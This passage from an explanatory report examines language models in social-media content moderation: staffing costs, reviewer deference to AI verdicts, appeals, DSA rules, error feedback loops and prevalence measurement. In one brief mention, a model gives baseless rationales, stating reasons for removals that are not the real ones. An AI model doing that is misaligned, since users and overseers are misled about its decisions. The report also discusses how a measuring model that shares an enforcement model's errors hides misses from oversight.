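M is the number of moderators. The simulation assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour (r) over an eight-hour working day (h) and that three people review each tweet (k), so each additional moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day.

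The study estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages it covered. About 840 moderators could review them all if they saw no other tweets. But in the simulation, it took about 21,700 moderators to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets, because they also had to read many permitted tweets that the software had ranked highly.

Perspective API was too inaccurate to remove hateful tweets by itself, but it ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of its scores. Tonneau and colleagues then multiplied each tweet's score by the logarithm of its early engagement, so that reviewers saw widely read tweets first. Two thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% drew 80% of the engagement. Reviewing the most widely read tweets first therefore prevents much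 more exposure than reviewing the same number of hateful tweets at random.

With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the simulated system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing data. English, French and German users got meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users got almost none. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or 2.6% with one reviewer per tweet instead of three. With only one reviewer, however, nobody would be there to correct that person's mistakes, and the study's annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful.

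Some of the assumptions are generous. The simulation treats reviewers' decisions as correct and counts wages but not management or training. It also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then measures success by that same engagement. A real system would have to predict which tweets were about to spread. On the other hand, a newer model might rank tweets better and reduce the number of reviewers needed. The study tested GPT-5.1 only for yes-or-no answers, so the simulation did not use it.

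Still, the simulation shows why sending a fixed share of all posts to human reviewers is impractical on a large platform. Bluesky users publish about 2,600 posts a minute. Escalating a fifth of them would require about 310 reviewers on duty at all times, each handling 100 posts an hour.

### Do people defer to the model's verdict?

A reviewer can correct the model only if they are willing to disagree with it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants chose which provision of German criminal law a post broke. One group saw a single suggestion from an AI assistant with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help.

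| What the participant saw | Right when the AI was correct | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The single suggestion misled people most when it was wrong but plausible, such as suggesting incitement instead of hate speech. People noticed the error more easily when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post. When the AI was correct, the format with several arguments took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for the single suggestion.

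If the four percentages are accurate, the single suggestion gives better results overall when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. That may hold for ordinary cases, but the model is most likely to be wrong on escalated ones. In Hu's test, Gemma was right on only 74% of the half of cases where it was less confident. A platform that wants help with doubtful cases should therefore be wary of giving reviewers only the model's verdict.

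Participants who saw several arguments picked the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion, but they didn't choose milder penalties. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of those who saw several arguments chose a severe penalty, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other experiments found different reactions to a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label themes in transcripts of community conversations. The workers' labels moved strongly towards a language model's suggestions, and the workers felt more confident, but they didn't work faster. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Seeing the verdict of a more accurate model didn't improve their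 accuracy, which was 48.2% with the verdict and 49.8% without it. Copying the verdict should have raised it. Pointing out specific features of the conversation that were relevant to the decision raised accuracy to 60.9%.

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied bias in disputes between customers and merchants on the Chinese review platform Dianping. People judging the disputes alone favoured the merchants, who usually have more power, in five ways. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced four of these biases and removed one, but they strengthened another and introduced a new one. The suggestions actually drew on human moderators' decisions, so the experiment measured the effect of good advice with an AI label. A model with its own biases could have a worse effect.

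These experiments don't establish how professional moderators behave, because most participants were paid online volunteers. Professional moderators know the rules better but work under greater time pressure. The results suggest that what reviewers see on screen affects their decisions, and that platforms should test reviewers on cases given a deliberately wrong model verdict.

Deference to a model can also make it look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues graded a model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its measured performance rose significantly. Meta's comparison of new systems with its most experienced reviewers is therefore informative only if the reviewers decide before they see the systems' answers.

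### What an appeal can correct

An appeal involves the user, who has a strong reason to find the mistake and often has information the model lacked. The user may know that a post quoted a film or that a stranger had taken over the account. To use that information, the user must know which post the platform objected to and which rule it applied, and be able to explain the context to someone who can reverse the decision.

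Appeals mostly reveal false alarms, because users complain when they lose a post or an account. Someone whose abusive post stays up has no reason to complain. The target might report it, but many violating posts have no identifiable target or reach an audience that approves of them.

Even for false alarms, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 30 of the wrongful removals and 45 of the other 900, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 40% of appeals will succeed. But only 10% of the removals were wrong, and 70 of those remain undiscovered. A platform that made appeals harder to file could reduce the number of successful ones without making fewer mistakes.

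An appeal also needs a reviewer that doesn't tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If a model wrongly removes 100 posts and a second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses upholds 10% of the removals, 10 errors remain. If the same model judges the same posts with the same prompt, it may uphold nearly all 100 removals. Randomness in the model's output might reverse a few borderline decisions, but which ones it reverses would depend on chance.

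A model can be useful in appeals if it receives new information. In Kumar and colleagues' test, showing GPT-3.5 the parent comment helped it correct many of its false alarms. A platform could also give the model the user's explanation, the surrounding conversation or the account's history. It could use a different model for the appeal, although the two models may share weaknesses. Users may not trust the second decision if they believe it was automatic.

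### The Oversight Board's ruling on a banned account

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) was the Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe, but it criticised how the process treated both the journalist and users who lose their accounts.

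Meta made a serious mistake in this case by not reviewing the threats promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company. Her first complaint led Meta to remove a post that called her a "whore", but Meta identified the two threats only after a second complaint. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Meta's internal experts decided to ban the account, so the case is evidence about whether dangerous posts reach a reviewer, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of language models.

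More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from users who said that they had never received an explanation for a ban or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments suggest which parts of the process fail when a ban is wrong. They can't show how often bans are wrong, because the commenters are not a random sample and the Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal.

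The Board said a fair process should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal, and what part automation played. Users should still be able to see this after losing their account, and they should be able to give written reasons, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire" that connect the case to an exception in the rules.

The Oversight Board says an appeal against a ban is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. The Board accepts that AI can help with appeals but wants platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially when a single violation can lead to a ban. Short of a ban, Meta only stops Instagram accounts from broadcasting live. It doesn't suspend them temporarily, so a mistaken ban can't be reduced to a short suspension.

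These are guiding principles, not formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. Meta said in March that people would continue to decide appeals against disabled accounts. If so, figures on how long a person spends on each appeal would help explain the commenters' reports of almost instant rejections.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these protections compulsory. Article 17 applies to hosting services, including social networks, when they restrict content or accounts because of illegal material or a breach of their own rules. The platform must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, which includes:

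- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the platform used automated means to find the content or to make the decision, where that applies
- the law or platform rule concerned, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Exceptions include deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers much spam. A language model can fill in these fields fluently, but the stated reason may not be the real one, as the baseless rationales in Liu and colleagues' training runs showed. A user who receives a false reason may argue against the wrong point in the appeal.

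Article 20 requires online platforms, except for most small companies, to run a free electronic complaints system. Users have at least six months to complain. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, careful and non-arbitrary way, and must reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. People who reported content as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the system can reveal some misses, but only in content that someone reported.

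The article also requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which a platform may not make solely by automated means. An appeals process in which a model rejects complaints with no human involvement would break this rule. The rule does not cover the original removal or ban, which a model can make alone.

The wording doesn't expressly require a person to examine every complaint from scratch, so a platform might argue that staff who approve a model's recommendations are supervising it. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, more than half of the people who saw a single wrong suggestion chose the wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt that this kind of supervision is enough. A regulator could test the safeguard by placing known mistakes among the complaints and counting how many the staff reverse.

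## How do users and platforms change the errors over time?

A test measures a model's errors at one moment. After launch, users learn which posts the system removes and change what they write. The platform then retrains the model, edits the prompt or moves the threshold, and users react again. This feedback loop can amplify or dampen errors.

Researchers have observed many of the individual steps but few complete loops. In this table, "measured" means someone observed the effect, "modelled" means it follows from mathematics or a simulation, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning about how people and systems behave.

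| Loop | Effect on errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users reword posts | Amplifies misses, and false alarms after an update | Retraining modelled, size of the effect argued |
| Users censor themselves | Hides false alarms, so they persist | Reaction to removal measured on one forum, the rest argued |
| Groups file false reports | Amplifies false alarms | Argued |
| Users leave | Hides errors and moves some violations elsewhere | Departures observed, effect on error rates argued |
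| Removal cuts off later evidence | Lets errors persist unless people check samples | Modelled and tested in other fields, argued for moderation |
| Model labels train the next model | Dampens random errors, amplifies consistent ones | One round measured, repeated rounds argued |
| Platforms tune to complaints | Dampens visible errors, amplifies hidden ones | Fewer false alarms measured at Meta, rise in misses unclear |
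| AI measures its own enforcement | Hides shared errors | Modelled |
| Staff cuts remove people who notice faults | Amplifies errors | Employees' accounts, full loop argued |

### Users reword their posts

When a model starts removing posts that contain a certain term, some people switch to a misspelling, an emoji or an ordinary word with a private meaning. The model misses the new version until somebody notices it, gathers examples and updates the system. Then people change the wording again. Human moderators can't produce training data fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech, according to Kath and colleagues. An update can also cause false alarms if most people use the new term innocently.

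Suppose a model catches 80% of violations in familiar wording and 20% of those in coded wording. If the coded share of violations rises from 10% to 50%, the model's recall falls from 74% to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. A test on posts from before the rise would still give 74%.

A platform that puts its rules in a prompt can add a new term within hours, which should shorten the time during which the model misses posts that use it. Meta says that its newer systems understand fast-changing code words and emoji meanings, but it gives no error rates for them. Kath and colleagues note that language models also make it easier for abusive users to produce large amounts of varied, personalised abuse.

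In a threat report on the first half of the year, Meta (2026) found that enforcement tends to displace organised groups without eliminating them. For example, pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia coincided with signs that the operations were moving to new countries.

Performative prediction occurs when a model's predictions change what it is trying to predict. These predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts deliberate attempts to fool a model as one case of performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions influence people's behaviour, that behaviour produces new data, and the platform retrains the model on that data.

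In symbols, θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the posts that people write while that model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a score that is higher for worse mistakes. Each retraining picks new settings to suit the posts that the current model provoked:

θ_next = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(post; θ) over posts from D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the posts it provokes gives back the same model. Retraining settles at such a point if users react weakly enough to each update. The mathematical condition is

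ε < γ / β

where ε is how far the posts shift for a given change in the settings, γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is how strongly a shift in the posts changes the slope of the loss. If each update provokes half as much rewording as the one before, the changes soon die out. If each provokes more than the last, retraining may never settle.

The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large language models don't have, so it can't predict how a real platform will behave. Stability also doesn't guarantee good moderation. If rule-breakers settle on wording that no update can catch without flagging too many ordinary posts, retraining will change nothing and the model will keep missing their posts.

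### Self-censorship, false reports and departures

Removing a post can improve its author's behaviour. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. Moderators there take some time to act, so the study could compare what a user wrote before and after a comment was removed. It found a positive effect, but it could examine only one comment before the removal and one after, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts. ChangeMyView also has unusually good moderation and committed members, so the result may not apply to other forums.

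People may learn from wrongful removals in the same way and start avoiding a permitted topic. In the invented example in the first section, the model flagged 80 violating posts and 120 permitted ones. If caution stops people from writing half of those permitted posts, the false alarms fall to 60 and precision rises from 40% to 57%. The platform then has less reason to fix the model, even though the model has not improved. This loop is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no record.

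Organised false reporting works by getting more of a target's posts checked. On Bluesky, Gemini raises a false alarm on one permitted post in 66. Suppose a campaigner has written 200 permitted posts and a router passes 2.5% of them to the model. Five posts reach it, and at that rate the expected number of false alarms is less than 0.1. If opponents report all 200 and every report triggers a check, the expected number is three, which could be enough for a ban under a strike system. The damage grows if the platform also uses reports as training labels, because the next model learns to flag posts like the campaigner's. A platform could weaken this feedback loop by giving less weight to reports from people whose past reports were mostly wrong.

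Other users leave the platform. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation research, describes right-wing users who complained of censorship and moved to less restrictive sites such as Parler and Gab. If these users broke the rules often, the prevalence of violations falls on the old platform, but some continue on the new one.

A model can also look better when wrongly penalised users leave. In the earlier example of two language communities, the model flagged 63 of community A's 900 permitted posts and 7 of community B's 900, an overall false-alarm rate of 3.9%. If half of A's members leave, the overall rate falls to 2.9%, but those who stay face the same risk of a wrongful removal as before.

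### What a platform can't learn from removed posts

If a judge denies bail, no one learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this example to explain why it's hard to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers, whose decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in newer AI systems, whose evaluation data comes from the decision process they are supposed to improve.

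Moderation has a milder version of this problem. The platform keeps removed posts, so a reviewer can still judge whether a post broke the rules. But nobody will find out whether readers would have understood it as a joke, reported it or acted on a threat it contained. Readers can react to posts that stay up, but few of those posts reach a reviewer. If the platform trains its next model on reviewed posts, the training set will contain many examples of what the current model flags and few of what it misses.

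Uneven checking can produce a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts, and 200 posts in each group break the rules. Reviewers check a random 30% of the first group's posts and 10% of the second's, and find about 60 and 20 violations. The first group appears to break the rules three times as often. If the platform uses those counts to decide how many of each group's posts to check next, it will keep finding the same difference.

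*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. For example, a lenient reviewer might leave up 95% of posts and a strict one 90%, with similar caseloads. The platform can see the outcomes of all the posts the lenient reviewer left up. It can have the model pick more of those posts to remove until 90% of the caseload remains, then compare the harm from the remaining posts with the harm from those the strict reviewer left up.

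That comparison requires reviewers who differ. A platform that sends every case to one model lacks this variation and would have to create it deliberately, for instance by leaving up a small random sample of the posts the model flags. That may be acceptable for mild insults but not for threats.

Sampling weakens this loop without leaving harmful posts up. Meta can find false alarms in the samples it uses to estimate precision, but to find misses it would need random samples of posts that the system passed.

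Outside researchers have even less information. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook posts from around the time of the 2021 Capitol riot, but could study only posts deleted after publication. Its data tended to lack posts that disappeared quickly, which could make Facebook's moderation look slower than it was. Users had engaged with the deleted posts in the data more than 10.8 million times.

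### When a model's labels train the next model

If a model labels the training data for its successor, the successor may inherit its mistakes. The evidence so far suggests this depends on the kind of mistake. In the media-bias project from the first section, classifiers trained only on labels from language models performed about as well as those trained on expert labels. On a standard measure of agreement with the right answers, they also scored 5% to 9% higher than the models that produced the labels.

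A classifier trained on a language model's labels can be more accurate than the model because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, especially if several models vote on each label. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so the classifier will probably learn them. In experiments that Kath and colleagues review, two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

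These experiments cover a single round of training, but small losses could add up over several rounds. If each new model learns only from the violations the last one found, and fails to recognise another 5% of them, recall falls from 67% to 52% in five rounds. This calculation assumes that nobody adds new human labels, which would slow the decline.

The source of the human labels also affects which errors a model learns about. According to the Heise report described in the first section, Meta trained Gemini partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals. Appeals mostly concern content that the platform removed, so a model trained on them will learn more about past false alarms than about past misses.

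### Tuning the system to complaints

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 misses in a week. If 30% of the wrongly flagged users complain and readers report 2% of the missed posts, staff receive 300 complaints about false alarms and 20 about misses. A team that tries only to minimise complaints would accept up to 15 more misses to avoid one false alarm. This is equivalent to setting λ to 1/15 in Hu's formula for weighting errors, regardless of how harmful the platform thinks a miss is.

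So the team raises the threshold or adds exceptions to the prompt. Complaints fall, which looks like success, but missed violations accumulate until one causes a scandal. The team then lowers the threshold again under public pressure. The platform can swing between too strict and too lenient without ever measuring both kinds of error together.

Meta's recent history fits the first half of this pattern. In January 2025, the company announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. In the third quarter, Meta reported that nudity and violent content had become more prevalent on Facebook and Instagram, as had bullying and harassment on Facebook.

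Meta says the increases came largely from changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the prevalence samples, so they may not mean that it traded false alarms for misses. But an outside count points to a real deterioration. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. Meta's looser rules may permit some of those comments, and leaving those up wouldn't be a miss.

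### When AI measures its own enforcement

Platforms find out how much they miss mainly by measuring prevalence. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples content that people have seen and labels it to estimate how much shouldn't have been there. If a language model labels the sample and has the same weaknesses as the model that enforces the rules, the measurement misses the errors it was meant to detect.

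Take the million Bluesky posts from the earlier calculation, of which 27,000 break the rules. With a recall of 0.67, the enforcement model removes 18,090 of these and misses 8,910. A second model then labels every post that is still up. Leaving false alarms out of the count, the results would be:

| Measuring model | Missed violations it finds | Measured prevalence among remaining posts |
|---|---|---|
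| Makes the same errors | 0 | 0% |
| Makes independent errors, with recall 0.67 | 5,970 | 0.61% |
| Makes no errors | 8,910 | 0.91% |

The model with independent errors also misses a third of what it should find, but if human labels have established its recall, the platform can divide 5,970 by 0.67 to recover the true number. This correction doesn't work for a measuring model with the same errors as the enforcement model, because its result is zero. If users then change their wording and the enforcement model's recall drops to 0.5, the misses rise to 13,500 and the measuring model with the same errors still finds none.

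Two real models will usually share some but not all of their errors, so the result would fall between the first two rows. The result is likely to be closer to zero when the models are more closely related.

#### Pinterest's method

Pinterest has used a language model to measure prevalence every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the procedure:

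1. Software draws a random sample of the day's content. An item is more likely to enter the sample if many people saw it or if Pinterest's safety models gave it a high risk score.
2. A language model reads the policy and labels each item, with a short reason and a confidence level.
3. The software gives each item a weight that cancels out its higher or lower chance of selection, then estimates the share of all views that went to violating content.

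The labels serve only for measurement and never lead to removals. The enforcement models influence which items are sampled but don't label them, and even an item with a very low risk score has some chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true figure, although the margin of error grew by 63%.

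Before launch, policy experts label a test set, and the platform compares the model's prevalence estimate with one based on majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, reviewers label a random part of the daily sample, and staff periodically retest the model on fresh expert labels. These checks matter because switching models could change the measured prevalence even if nothing on the platform had changed. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above.

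False alarms distort the estimate most when violations are rare. If true prevalence is θ, the labelling model's recall is r and its false-alarm rate is f, then

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the measured figure is 0.19%, almost double the truth. A labelling model with Gemini 3.5's error rates on Bluesky would give about 1.6%, or 16 times the truth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false alarms low. If human checks have established r and f, it can also reverse the distortion:

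θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when false alarms become common relative to the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the model's and people's labels is almost as big as the changes it wants to detect.

These checks make it easier to find posts that both the enforcement and measuring models miss, but some could still go unnoticed. For example, both kinds of model might miss a new coded term. Posts with low risk scores rarely enter the sample, so human reviewers might not see the term for some time. Dobi and colleagues don't report how often the two kinds of model miss the same posts. They also keep the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the mathematics but not the results.

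#### Meta's plan

In March 2026 Meta said that it was using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content and that its next reports would reflect this. In the overview of the next report, Meta credits language models with the drop of about 0.03 percentage points in nudity on Facebook described earlier, but it does not say whether people or AI labelled the sample.

A change in labelling alone could produce a shift of that size. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. The fall on Facebook may well be real, but readers can't be sure without knowing whether the labelling method changed.

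Meta says that people measure the performance of its AI systems and that it monitors every model after launch. To settle the question about prevalence, it could have people and AI label the same samples for several quarters and publish both results, with separate figures for the posts that its enforcement models passed.

### Staff cuts and the loss of people who notice faults

All these checks need people with enough time and knowledge to recognise a mistake. In spring 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Those figures cover the whole company, not just moderation.

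In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were handling moderation. Accounts of the Guardian article differ on the size of the staff cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams kept two thirds or half of their staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24, reports that layoffs cut some teams by half or two thirds. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

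The employees said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. One added that even people who know someone at Meta have trouble reaching anybody who can help. This would make the Oversight Board's case of the threatened journalist more worrying, since Meta acted on those threats only after she complained to people she knew there.

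If the employees are right, cutting reviewers could lead to more cuts. With fewer reviewers, Meta finds and corrects fewer errors and has fewer human labels for testing the models. The recorded error rate then stays low, which seems to justify cutting more reviewers. The employees' accounts support the early steps of this cycle, but nobody has shown that lower recorded error rates led to further cuts.

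Weak outside evidence suggests that wrongful removals have increased. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. The monthly rate rose about sixfold. But the count depends on which cases come to the group's attention, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

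Meta rejects the employees' account. It points to the test results discussed earlier, in which its newer systems made fewer mistakes than people on average, and says that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal. It calls claims of politically biased enforcement baseless. The employees and Meta could both be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average but make more in some languages or take longer to correct them. Meta's averages don't measure how long mistakes last before someone fixes them, and staff cuts could easily lengthen that time.

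## What happens to people when moderation goes wrong?

Someone who is wrongly banned can lose an income, professional contacts or twenty years of photographs. A missed threat can leave its target in danger. Most of the evidence for these harms is testimony, which shows how severe the damage can be but not how common it is. Platforms publish estimates of their error rates and of the prevalence of violating content, but not of how much income users lose or how many targets stop posting.

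### People who lose their accounts

One night in March 2026, Camille Hanson woke to find a notice that Meta intended to delete her accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The accounts had nearly a million followers, and Hanson and her husband, working from Portugal, taught English for a living. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case from a July 2026 New York Times report. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, never said which post had broken them. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal, told her it would permanently delete all her information, and ruled out another review.

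The Times also reported on Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If that is true, the cases show how wrongful bans affect people, but not how often language models cause them. Outsiders can't verify the reply, and as reported it covers only the bans, not the systems that handled the appeals.

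An earlier wave of bans, in 2025, involved accusations of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to the technology site TechRound. They described losing personal photos, business pages and contact lists, and some feared the police would get involved. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of wrongly suspended accounts in the thousands. Meta admitted some errors but denied a widespread problem.

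A moderation system with a very low error rate can still falsely accuse thousands of people. If it checked a billion accounts and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would falsely accuse 10,000 people. Each would also suffer more than someone who loses an account over alleged spam, because customers, relatives or the police might believe the accusation.

Human review doesn't always correct a moderation error. Slashdot, summarising the BBC's reporting, describes a man who spent a month appealing an Instagram ban. A human moderator reportedly checked his case and upheld the ban. Instagram later restored the account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

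Removing one account can also take down others linked to it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, interviewed Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. He lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-rental project because Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to them. When he tried to appeal, he saw a page stating that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

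PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists, lost its Instagram page and its credibility. Its founder says festivals began to question whether the organisation was stable, and some stopped replying. She paid for a Meta subscription that promises human support, but she reached a person only once, and that person couldn't help. In TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’*, a woman who lost two decades of data and contacts says she could reach only chatbots.

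These reports agree on many details, but people who talk to journalists aren't a random sample, and some bans that users call wrongful may be correct. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but people can sign it without having lost an account. A German regulator has slightly more systematic figures. It received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, most commonly that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why.

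### Errors during elections and protests

A short suspension can do a lot of damage if it comes at the wrong time. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity. The next day it said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

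In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting the sharing of some of his posts before the October election. The electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either side and blamed technical errors. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, compared with the week Hanson waited for a refusal.

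Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of valid votes, and there is no estimate of how many votes the restrictions affected. In its reported explanations, Meta doesn't say that a language model made the moderation decision in either case. Wisniak argues that language models are likely to misjudge protests and crises because unusual events are scarce in their training data. The No Kings case isn't good evidence for this because, according to Meta, the security system reacted to a pattern of activity, not to the posts' content.

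### People left exposed by misses

Misses can prolong a threat. In the case of the threatened journalist, the five posts that Meta referred to the Oversight Board date from December 2024 to July 2025. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation that works in West Asia and North Africa, quotes the Board's conclusion that Meta's slow response exposed her to an "intolerable risk for a period". SMEX's helpdesk received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026. The organisation says platforms now respond more slowly to reports of online violence, but it doesn't give response times with that claim.

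Wisniak argues that missed abuse makes people, particularly women and marginalised groups, censor themselves or leave a platform, and that it leads to violence offline. The argument is plausible, but Wisniak doesn't estimate how often these harms occur or how many of them result from errors by language models.

The best measurements are of exposure to harmful content. In early 2025, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of viewed content to 0.07–0.08%, according to TechRound, or about 100,000 more views of bullying in every billion. Violent and graphic content rose to roughly 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of that increase to tuning its filters to make fewer wrongful removals. But these percentages count a stranger's view of an insult the same as a view by the person it targets, so they are a poor measure of how badly anyone was hurt.

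The published figures on fraud mostly cover what Meta stopped. Particle News' *Meta launches global AI support* reports Meta's results from early tests, in which the new systems dealt with about 5,000 scam attempts a day and user reports about the most-impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. These figures don't include how many scams still got through or how much money people lost.

Fraud can also lead to a wrongful ban, as when hackers took over Rodney's accounts. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. The chatbot is not a moderation model, but an attack like this leaves the moderation system with many more accounts containing content their owners didn't write.

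### Communities that interpret their own rules

Suppose a forum for people recovering from addiction bans the promotion of drug use, and a member writes candidly about a relapse. Volunteer moderators discuss whether the post would help other members or tempt them, and they remember the decision when a similar post appears. If the forum instead puts its rule in a prompt, a model can classify the post in seconds, and the moderators may never have that discussion.

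Neumann and colleagues argue that such discussions are part of how a community governs itself, and that handing decisions to a model weakens this process in several ways. Moderators who no longer apply the rules lose the knowledge they need to revise them. The community may start wording its rules to suit the model. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, so members can't see the instructions used to judge their posts.

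On large platforms, specialists traditionally test and adjust guidelines with moderators and outside experts. Neumann and colleagues worry that a prompt compresses the resulting guidelines into one text written for a machine. They conclude that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does to a user.

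Neumann and colleagues argue that this loss occurs, but they didn't compare communities before and after they adopted a model, so its size is unknown. They also assume more discussion than many communities have. In a 2024 talk published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), the former Facebook policy writer Dave Willner said that a few thousand people moderate half of Reddit and that paid moderators usually work from a rough memory of the rules. A model that handled routine spam might leave volunteers more time for difficult cases.

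That division of labour would answer much of the criticism if the model could recognise which cases deserve discussion. But in the study of sexist comments in Arabic, models were barely better than chance at identifying which comments people disagreed about. A forum could instead let any member ask for a discussion, and have moderators review a random sample of the model's decisions.

Members also have little influence over the underlying model. Wisniak writes that the people who test and correct language models are mostly technical experts from well-off backgrounds. Models could make participation easier, for example by summarising feedback in many languages, but Wisniak finds that developers largely exclude the affected communities.

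### The same error on many platforms

Only a few companies build the largest models, so many platforms adapt the same ones. Wisniak calls the result "algorithmic monoculture". In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, Wisniak gives the hypothetical example of Meta's Llama treating pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content. Other platforms that built on Llama would then inherit the error unless they corrected it.

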